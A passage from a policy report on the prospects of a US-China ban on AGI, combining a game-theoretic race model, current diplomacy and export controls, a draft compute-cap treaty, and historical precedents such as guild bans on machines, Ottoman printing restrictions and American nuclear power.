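| The first pauses, the second races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both countries race and get 0.28, although both would have got 0.50 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries would not keep a promise to pause, because each would gain by breaking it.

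When C is 3, each country prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The countries could settle into both pausing or both racing, depending on whether they trust each other. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the real-world contest is a trust dilemma of this kind.

The game changes from the first kind to the second when C passes about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, a country does best to pause even if its rival races. If the loser shared in some of the benefits, so that W was 0.7, these thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

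A large lead makes agreement harder. Suppose one country is so far ahead that it would win 90 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. With C at 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. But the rival races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. It would join the pause only if C were above about 3.7.

In the model, countries must fear losing control of superintelligence more to keep a lasting ban than to keep a pause, because a pause lets them build it later and a ban does not. Suppose each country values life under the ban at 0.5, and one that secretly broke the ban would be certain to win. If countries put the chance of losing control at 15 per cent, cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from losing control, so they keep to the ban only if C is above 2.3. If they put the chance at 1 per cent, C would have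 to be above 49.

The third part of the rivalry argument therefore depends on what governments believe. If they think AGI is fairly safe, they will want to cheat on any ban, and only outside enforcement could hold them to it. They will keep a ban if they think AGI is dangerous enough and trust their rivals to keep it too.

The model leaves out important factors. It assumes two countries that choose once, but real governments can change course, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries would make restraint harder. They also note that the party in power in Washington may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement.

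### What the two governments have said and done

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. President Trump's recent speeches are evidence against this. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called AI "almost completely good", although he said its bad elements needed careful management. He added that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

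China's president, Xi Jinping, sounds more cautious but has not proposed to stop either. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency. In July he had promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own, which would spread the technology further.

In September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on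 AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The two governments have announced no limits on what either may build. The incident channel could still make a later ban more likely, because each government would learn about the other's accidents and might fear its own systems more.

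#### China's limits on AI services

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

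China's AI rules restrict deployment but barely affect development. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that research and develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and keep it in-house. That fits the prediction that a one-party state would rather control AGI than go without it.

#### Export controls

The United States is trying to slow China's AI development without restricting its own. For years it has required licences to sell advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November now restricts such rentals.

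Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the computing power of more than about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). They also need a licence to send most advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. Officials will decide case by case on applications from data centres that serve Chinese companies, so some may be approved (The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

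A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could still train a model with 10²⁵ operations in about 13 months, at the efficiency developers usually get. Training one with 10²⁶ would take more than ten years, so the rule, if enforced, could make it hard to train the largest models abroad. Smuggling is the obvious weakness. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents chips to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026).

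If the United States banned AGI at home, export controls would lengthen the delay by slowing everyone else. They could also make China less willing to join the ban, because in the two-country game, the further behind a country is, the greater its fear of losing control of AGI must be for it to pause. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless.

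### A proposal for a joint ban

For several years, researchers have been drafting treaties to stop the race. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a much more detailed treaty in 2025. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, but would also halt development before anyone built an AGI able to automate AI research.

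The United States and China would lead the agreement and initially make up its executive council, each with a veto. Other countries could join, and Taiwan could accept inspections without being a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A technical body would run the system day to day and could change the limits, subject to the council's veto.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
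| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Even running at full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold. Members would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, protect whistleblowers, and offer them asylum.

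Countries that stayed out of the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The agreement would last until researchers had a strong record of making AI safe, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades.

#### Objections and replies

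Neither government currently wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues admit this and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence, such as sharing information. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the risk. That may still happen, but Trump's speech in Shenzhen, a year after they wrote in 2025, shows no sign of such a change.

Critics also worry that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by giving them lists of researchers and control over computing. Supporters reply that uncontrolled development is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon, because otherwise people would live under surveillance for decades to avoid a distant danger.

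Cheating by one of the two leading members would be hard to deal with. Surprise inspections need the consent of the whole council, so while China and the United States were its only members, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own spies and satellites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so governments can agree to more inspection than they would like.

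A member could also cheat openly by seizing its monitored data centres and starting a large training run. If members destroyed their chips instead of monitoring them, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of warning. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they accept the greater risk.

Every country must also follow the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs. Unlike a nuclear treaty, a ban on AGI might not survive a single such failure. Even suspicion of a secret project could end the ban, since leaders who thought a rival was about to succeed might abandon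 the agreement and try to build superintelligence first.

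## Past bans won by threatened trades and industries

Towns and countries have often banned a new machine or product to protect people who made their living from the old one, usually while a neighbour kept using the new one. Many of these bans lasted for decades. They are the closest precedents for incumbents stopping AGI, although it is harder to establish how much each ban delayed its technology than how long it remained law.

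### The ribbon loom

The engine loom, which spread from the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, let one weaver make several silk ribbons at once, where a traditional loom made only one. A book published in Venice in 1636 claims that the council of Danzig had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned to protect the weavers, though this may be a legend.

Dutch authorities restricted the loom for several decades before allowing it on conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676. In 1685 the emperor forbade it throughout the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany. A later emperor repeated the order in 1719, which suggests that many people were ignoring it. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765, eighty years after the imperial ban.

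Basel lay just outside the Empire. Around 1670 its weavers copied a loom from Haarlem, and rural cottagers used it to make ribbons more cheaply than French competitors could, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. Burghartz writes in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus 1670–1810* that mass-producing silk ribbons was a main driver of the city's growth, despite long conflicts over new techniques. German weavers therefore had to compete with the loom even where it was banned. To protect them fully, officials would have had to stop the ribbons, which were easy to smuggle, at the border.

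In August 1675, London's weavers rioted for four days and destroyed at least 85 engine looms belonging to 24 owners, according to Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*. They did not win a lasting ban, and the looms remained in use.

### Why guilds could block machines in some places

Most of the weavers who opposed the loom belonged to guilds, associations of masters with the exclusive right to practise a trade in their town. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer expressed the guilds' fear of new tools when he wrote that if one shoemaker could make 70 shoes in a day where others made 20, a hundred or more shoemakers would be ruined. Rulers enforced the guilds' monopolies in return for loans, gifts and help with collecting taxes.

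The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, whose book on guilds AIER quotes, argues that guilds directly opposed innovation. One of her examples is Dutch shipbuilding. Town guilds introduced no major design improvements after about 1630 and were left repairing old ships, while almost all new ships were built in the Zaanstreek, a district without guilds.

Across Europe, manufacturing and new machines tended to spread where guilds could not block them. The Rhineland was divided into many small states, so an entrepreneur blocked by a guild in one could get a factory permit from the ruler of another, and English textile machines arrived there early. Austria and Württemberg were larger and kept powerful guilds, which held back new machines well into the nineteenth century. In Normandy in 1782, 85 per cent of cotton manufacturing took place in small enclaves that no guild controlled. England's new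 machines spread in Manchester and Birmingham, which had no guilds, rather than in the old guild towns.

Other historians judge the guilds less harshly. In *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, edited by Epstein and Prak (2008), Ulrich Pfister points out that guilds trained the skilled workers needed for an innovation, even when their members resisted it. Francesca Trivellato's chapter on Venice finds that guilds accepted some innovations and rejected others, and that merchants usually wanted labour-saving machines while skilled artisans did not. If so, a guild's position depended on which of its members had more power.

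#### Market size

Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente offer a more general explanation on the economics site VoxEU. Let π be the profit a firm would make from a new machine if its workers did not object, and R the cost of overcoming their resistance. Workers can block the machine when

0 < π < R

If π is negative, no firm wants the machine, so workers have no reason to organise. If π is greater than R, the firm can afford to defeat the workers or to win over the government.

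Suppose a machine costs £1,000 a year and saves £1 on every piece of cloth, and that overcoming the workers' resistance to it would cost another £3,000 a year. A firm selling 500 pieces would lose money on the machine even without resistance. A firm selling 2,000 would gain £1,000, which is too little to cover the cost of overcoming the workers. A firm selling 5,000 would gain £4,000, which is enough, so it would buy the machine. Guilds should therefore be strongest in medium-sized markets. Desmet and Parente find this pattern in 55 Italian cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries, with guilds less common in the smallest and largest cities.

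The pattern has clear exceptions, such as Venice, which had well over 100,000 inhabitants and kept its guilds until the republic fell in 1797. Large cities differed from small ones in their politics as well as their markets. Many economic historians instead think guilds lost their power once Enlightenment thinkers had persuaded educated people that innovation benefits society as a whole.

Individual cases do suggest that competition matters. In the late seventeenth century, Lille relaxed its guilds' training rules because rural Flemish weavers were taking its trade. Three centuries later, American iron-ore miners gave up restrictive work practices after Brazilian ore began to undercut them, and productivity rose quickly.

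If Desmet and Parente are right, workers would find AGI very hard to block, because its market is the whole world and π would be enormous. But competition between places weakens a ban only if the product can travel. Ribbons, ships and iron ore can travel, and so can legal or medical advice from a foreign AI, which anyone with an internet connection could obtain, but surgery mostly cannot.

#### A national ban on a fashionable cloth

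A kingdom could shut out competition better than a town could. In 1686 France banned importing printed cotton from India and printing cotton at home, to protect its older textile trades. The ban lasted until 1759, far longer than any similar ban elsewhere in Europe (Crosby 2016), though French people kept wearing smuggled prints.

Crosby disputes that protection explains all 73 years of the ban. The government kept it partly because its policies conflicted and because it feared that poor French prints would damage the country's reputation for quality. Blaming cotton printers also drew attention away from the older trades' other problems, such as the loss of skilled workers. A law won by a threatened trade can evidently outlast its original reason if others find it useful.

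### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The best-known long ban, the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Turkish, may never have existed. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, but the empire did not officially permit a press for Turkish, then written in Arabic characters, until 1727. By the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned such printing in 1485 on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Printing threatened copyists, who wrote books out by hand, and religious scholars, who controlled teaching.

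#### Was there a ban?

Nobody has found either of the decrees that supposedly banned Ottoman printing. The historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the story to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence for it. Blair (2023), in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, explains that Schwartz found only two decrees by sultans about printing, and neither banned it. A decree of 1588 protected two Italian merchants who imported books printed in Arabic, and one of 1727 allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to open a press. Schwartz argues, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), that European scholars embraced the story because it explained what they saw as Ottoman inferiority. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the claimed bans unfounded.

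Others think that something must have prevented Muslims from printing. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, note that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so the absence of an earlier printing ban proves little. They also cite the promise in the 1727 decree that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

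Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew the Ottoman Empire well in the late seventeenth century, denied that printing was illegal there. He wrote that the Turks had told Christians and Jews who offered to introduce the press that they did not want to deprive copyists of their living. He put the number of copyists in Constantinople at 90,000, which is hard to believe for a city of well under a million people. If he was right about the motive, concern for the copyists' trade held back printing without a law against it.

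Any Ottoman restriction on printing was also narrow. Jewish immigrants opened a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians opened one in the 1560s, each using their own alphabet. Christians in Aleppo were printing in Arabic by 1706. The evidence seems to fit an unwritten rule that Muslims needed the sultan's permission to print, and apparently none obtained it before Müteferrika.

#### Why a sultan might refuse

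Coşgel and his colleagues attribute the restriction to the sultan's need for legitimacy. Religious scholars taught people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made taxes easier to collect. The scholars owed their authority to the custom of learning texts in person from a teacher. If people could learn from printed books, the scholars would lose influence and the sultan would lose revenue.

In the model, θ measures how productively people are allowed to use a technology, from 1 (a complete ban) to θ* (unrestricted use). Output is S₀θ, and the ruler collects a share β₀e^(γθ) of it. If the technology weakens the ruler's legitimacy, γ is negative. Revenue is

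β₀S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

which peaks at θ = −1/γ. The ruler allows unrestricted use if this peak lies at or beyond θ*, permits only some uses if it lies between 1 and θ*, and bans the technology if γ is below −1.

Suppose unrestricted use would triple output, so θ* is 3. If γ is −0.2, unrestricted use doubles the ruler's revenue compared with a ban. If γ is −0.5, revenue peaks when θ is 2, at 21 per cent more than under a ban, so the ruler allows some uses and forbids others. If γ is −1.2, unrestricted use would cut revenue by 73 per cent, so the ruler bans the technology even though it would triple output. Acemoglu and Robinson's rulers block a technology because they fear losing power, but the ruler in this example may be perfectly secure and block it to protect tax revenue.

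The theory explains several things that religious conservatism alone does not. The Ottomans adopted firearms within a few decades of encountering them, because guns made it easier to conquer land and collect taxes. By 1450, European kings relied less on the Church for legitimacy, and a printer persecuted by one ruler could move to another's territory. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press by only 20 years, and more than 110 presses were operating in western Europe by 1480. By the eighteenth century, corruption had damaged the Ottoman scholars' reputation and sultans relied more on local notables, so the press was less of a threat to the sultans.

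Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, doubts that scholars and calligraphers opposed printing at all. The Empire's chief religious authority approved Müteferrika's press, on condition that educated people check the proofs. Senior judges helped revive it after his death, and a high-ranking scholar ran the official press from 1831. But this evidence comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and earlier scholars may have opposed printing.

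A bigger problem for any explanation based on law is that little changed after the 1727 decree allowed some printing. Istanbul's presses produced only 33 books in the rest of the century, about 13,000 copies in all, partly because Müteferrika's permit excluded religious books, which remained forbidden until 1802. But in the decade after 1831 new presses published 278 books, of which only 22 per cent were religious. Most of that growth was in subjects that the 1727 decree had already allowed. Perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the population could read in 1800, so weak demand probably explains much of the delay.

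### Steam carriages, margarine and jitneys

Later industries sought protection from parliaments and city councils. The resulting laws are better documented than the Ottoman one, and each left people some way to use the new technology.

Britain's Locomotive Acts restricted self-propelled vehicles. This benefited railways and the owners of horse-drawn coaches, but protecting them was not the only motive, because steam engines also damaged roads and frightened horses. From 1865 the law limited these vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a person to walk 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. Farmers and hauliers could tolerate this because their heavy engines were slow anyway. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required somebody to walk in front.

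The requirement that someone walk ahead of each car left little reason to own one. Some owners of imported cars ignored the rule in 1895. In 1896, after lobbying by motoring enthusiasts and would-be manufacturers, Parliament exempted light vehicles from it and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. The strict rules had lasted 31 years, but they can have held back the car in Britain for ten years at most, because Karl Benz patented his car in Germany only in 1886. French and German firms built a car industry during that time.

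Margarine threatened American dairy farmers, who were numerous, well organised and spread over many states. Congress taxed it in 1886, and from 1902 charged 10 cents a pound on margarine coloured yellow to look like butter and a quarter of a cent on white margarine. Many states banned yellow margarine, and a few required sellers to dye it pink until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1898. Manufacturers responded by selling white margarine with a capsule of yellow dye, which customers kneaded in at home.

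The federal taxes on margarine lasted 64 years, until 1950. By then, butter shortages in the Second World War had accustomed households to margarine, and manufacturers had switched to American cottonseed and soybean oil, which gave the farmers who grew those crops a reason to lobby against the dairy farmers. Consumers had put up with the restrictions for decades, and repeal came once a second organised industry wanted it. Wisconsin, the leading dairy state, kept its ban on yellow margarine from 1895 to 1967, and its residents drove to Illinois to buy it.

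Jitneys were private cars that carried passengers along busy streets, usually for five cents. They appeared in Los Angeles in 1914 and threatened the electric street railways. Mercatus Center's *Do Governments Impede Transportation Innovation?* explains that the railways held monopolies and helped subsidise the cities, so they could lobby cheaply. The jitneys' customers were a small group, mostly businessmen and younger people living downtown. Cities demanded costly licences and insurance bonds or kept jitneys off the main streets. The number of jitneys nationwide fell from about 60,000 in 1915 to about 6,000 in 1918.

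The rules against jitneys, private cars whose owners sold rides, were local, but so many cities adopted them that jitneys almost disappeared. Separate national licensing laws could together keep AI out of medicine in much the same way. In many cities, selling such rides stayed illegal or impractical until companies such as Uber and Lyft pushed for change in the 2010s, about a century later. The rules did not save the street railways, because their passengers bought cars, which no city had banned, and most of the lines closed within fifty years.

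According to the Mercatus Center's summary, the railways succeeded partly because the jitney had only a small advantage over a tram. This agrees with Comin and Hobijn's finding about technologies that have a close predecessor.

### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skills

In the eighteenth century, British manufacturers wanted to keep new technology to themselves. A 1718 law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers in trades such as wool, iron and clockmaking to work abroad. Workers who ignored an order to come home could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and later extended the ban to other machines.

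These laws differ from the others because the manufacturers who obtained them already owned the new technology. They feared foreign competitors and wanted to delay the technology abroad, while British mills could use the machines freely. America's controls on AI chips are a modern equivalent.

People often evaded the ban. Samuel Slater, who had managed machinery in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the main machine in England. William Cockerill, another emigrant, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Even without a ban, a new technique would have taken some years to cross the Atlantic, so the ban probably delayed its arrival in the United States by well under 21 years.

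Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate from 1824, after accepting that it could not stop them. It began to license some machinery exports in 1825 and lifted the export ban in 1843. By then machine makers wanted customers abroad, while many textile manufacturers still wanted to keep good machines from foreign competitors.

Slater's career suggests that a country that banned AGI on its own would struggle to keep its researchers from working elsewhere. He needed no documents or equipment from England, only experience and an American investor. However, an AI researcher who emigrates still needs a great many chips, whereas a cotton mill could start small.

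### How long the bans lasted

| Restriction | Where it applied | Years in force | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon loom | Holy Roman Empire | 80 (1685–1765, when Saxony openly allowed it) | Using it secretly, or in Basel |
| Printed cotton | France | 73 (1686–1759) | Smuggling |
| Printing in Turkish | Ottoman Empire | Up to 242 (1485–1727), if there was a ban | Printing in other alphabets; importing books |
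| Locomotive Acts | Britain | 31 (1865–1896) | Driving slowly behind a person on foot |
| Federal margarine taxes | United States | 64 (1886–1950) | Buying it taxed, or colouring it at home |
| Yellow margarine | Wisconsin | 72 (1895–1967) | Buying it in Illinois |
| Jitneys | Many American cities | About 100 (1915 to the 2010s) | Driving one's own car |
| Emigration of skilled workers | Britain | 106 (1718–1824) | Leaving in secret |
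| Export of cotton machinery | Britain | 69 (1774–1843) | Building it abroad from memory |

These cases are biased toward technologies that eventually succeeded, because writers on technology remember the laws that look foolish now. The table mostly omits campaigns that never won a law, like that of London's ribbon weavers, so it cannot show how often threatened trades win bans. It also omits any technology that a ban killed so early that nobody remembers it.

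With that caution, the table is good evidence for the last of the five steps. A law won by a threatened trade can easily last thirty years, and often more than sixty. Legislatures seldom repealed such a law merely because it was wasteful. They repealed laws when another organised group wanted them gone, as the soybean growers and machine makers did, or when people were already ignoring them.

The table is much weaker evidence for long delays. None of the restrictions covered every place that could use the technology, though few were purely local and several covered a whole country or empire. People nearby usually kept using it. Most restrictions also left a legal way to get much of the benefit. The restriction on Ottoman printing may have lasted the longest, but its existence is also the most doubtful.

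All of these laws restricted the use or spread of something that already existed, so they are precedents for a ban on deploying AGI rather than developing it. The emperor's order against the ribbon loom came closest to a development ban because it forbade owning the machine as well as selling its product, but by then the loom had been in use for decades.

Most of the banned technologies were also worth far less than AGI might be. A Wisconsin family that could not buy yellow margarine lost a few cents and some time kneading. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the growth AI could bring with that of the Industrial Revolution, and give about even odds that AI will automate most work and cause explosive growth by the end of this century. By Becker's reasoning, a ban on something so valuable would face much stronger opposition than the dairy farmers faced.

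Only printing and textile machinery come close to that value. Britain's textile machines were central to the Industrial Revolution, and they reached the United States and Belgium within about thirty years despite the law. The Ottoman case gives more support to the expectation of a long ban on AGI. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* argues that the late spread of the press reduced literacy in the parts of Europe that the Ottomans had ruled, so the harm was large and lasted for generations. The people harmed could not easily have known what they were missing, and those who could not read had little reason to demand books.

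## Past restraint driven by fear of harm

Fear of accidents, pollution or moral harm has held back several technologies that faced no opposition from guilds or rival trades. Of these, nuclear power is the closest parallel to AGI. It promised cheap energy and had government support, yet American utilities almost stopped building reactors for a generation.

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry, forecast that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.

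### American reactors before and after 1979

Utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors as the plants became slower and more expensive to build, though Congress never banned them. According to the think tank IFP, plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) finds that US nuclear regulation had already tightened sharply around 1970, years before the March 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission must assess each plant's environmental effects itself. Licensing then stopped for 18 months. Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken an average of 14 months, while applications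 filed after it took 33.

The rules for nuclear plants also kept changing. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a study cited in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). Some changes applied to half-built plants, so builders had to tear out finished work.

The accident added to these problems. Pielke reports that reactors under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Nuclear output still more than doubled by 1990 as utilities finished plants that already had approval, but between 1978 and 2013 no American utility began a reactor that it later completed.

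### How much of the cost came from regulation?

Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for the industry's high costs. Other researchers think it was only one of several causes.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Changing rules raised these costs by forcing engineers to redo designs, but bad management raised them too. Construction workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, and a survey attributed about a quarter of the lost time to missing materials and tools.

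Eash-Gates and colleagues separated the causes of rising costs more precisely for the containment building, the airtight structure around a reactor. Between 1976 and 2017, safety staff interrupting the work accounted for about 30 per cent of the increase in its cost. New designs accounted for another 30 per cent, and declining performance on site for most of the rest. Safety rules also influenced the designs, so regulation's full share was probably above 30 per cent. But the direct cost of the containment building is only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's total, and regulation's share could differ for other parts.

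Whether utilities would have kept building without regulation depends on how much of the cost increase it caused. If regulation caused 30 per cent of the rise from $1,000 to $9,000 per kilowatt, a plant would still have cost $6,600 per kilowatt without it, and utilities would probably have stopped ordering. If regulation caused 80 per cent, a plant would have cost $2,600 per kilowatt without it, and many utilities might have kept building.

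Reactors also had commercial problems. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates hurt projects that took years to earn anything. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, point out that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident.

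Cheap natural gas later made nuclear power even less attractive. The research group AI Impacts estimates that at South Korean construction costs, American nuclear electricity would cost about $60 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 to $70 for gas and $70 to $160 for coal. In the group's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger calculates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. Replacing gas would save little money and about a tenth as many lives. Regulation therefore probably did the most economic damage while coal was the main alternative.

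Opponents of nuclear power could delay a plant even when their objections failed. In an earlier study that Benson describes, officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections raised at licensing hearings. Yet permits took about 11 months longer when opponents raised the risk of accidents. The delays may have improved safety. Benson finds that a 1 per cent longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reported safety incidents, although he cannot show that the longer review was the cause.

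### France, South Korea and China

Other countries built reactors without the same increase in costs.

| Country | Change in construction cost | Typical building time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up about tenfold between the 1960s and 2000s | 40 to 60 months in the 1960s; 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | 65 to 90 months for its standard early series |
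| South Korea | Down about 40 per cent from the first reactor to the latest | 50 to 58 months, then 72 to 79 for newer, larger reactors |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then stable | 60 to 72 months |

The figures come from Pielke and from *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* by Liu, He and colleagues (2025). Liu and colleagues attribute China's success to stable rules, state financing and domestic suppliers, which sell some parts for half the price of imports. South Korea chose one design in 1984 and built it repeatedly, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from competing firms.

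Much of the international evidence comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Koomey and colleagues object that South Korea is the only one of the seven where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures come from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also argue that the French figures omit €33 billion, mostly interest, from a true total of €106 billion. These objections are good reasons to doubt that reactors naturally get cheaper with experience, but they don't explain why American costs rose so much more than French ones.

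These countries also show that American restraint did little to limit others. China had 58 reactors operating in 2024 and more than 30 under construction in 2025. It aims for about 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*.

American restraint may still have slowed reactor development everywhere. In *Muddling Along*, Heninger points out that countries building reactors today use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor is based on one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969, and its pebble-bed reactor is based on a German one from 1967. Companies that build few plants learn little about building better ones. The continued use of these old types is the best historical evidence that limits on using a technology can hold back its development, although engineers may also have kept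 them because they worked.

### The nuclear revival

Some countries went further than the United States and closed their reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and all four of the country's plants had shut by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected plans for new plants. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. A study cited by AI Impacts estimates that closing the first half of the German fleet added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution.

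Governments have since started to change course on nuclear power. Kentucky lifted a long-standing moratorium on new plants in 2017 (Shapero, *Evaluating Economic Factors in the Consideration of Applications*). Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. The United States now aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, has approved three advanced reactor projects in 2026. In March it approved TerraPower's plant in Wyoming, the first commercial reactor it had approved in nearly a decade. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the technical review took less than 18 months, nine months less than expected. The NRC later approved a reactor in Tennessee and a four-reactor plant in Texas, which Kovaleski describes in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*.

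These permits allow construction but not operation. TerraPower expects to finish building in 2031, and T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* reports that the Tennessee project has no announced construction date. The last new American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion. Builders had too few experienced workers after a gap of more than thirty years, so some effects of the old restraint have continued after the rules ended.

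Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, warn that courts, Congress and the president are all changing the rules for nuclear power at once. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends going further, for instance by abolishing mandatory hearings. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are adding to the pressure for new reactors because they want electricity for data centres. Restraint weakened, as it did with margarine, once another organised industry wanted the product.

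### Crops, embryos, aircraft and viruses

Germline editing makes changes to the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm that descendants inherit. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a virus more infectious or deadly to study it.

| Technology | Main restriction | What remained possible | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
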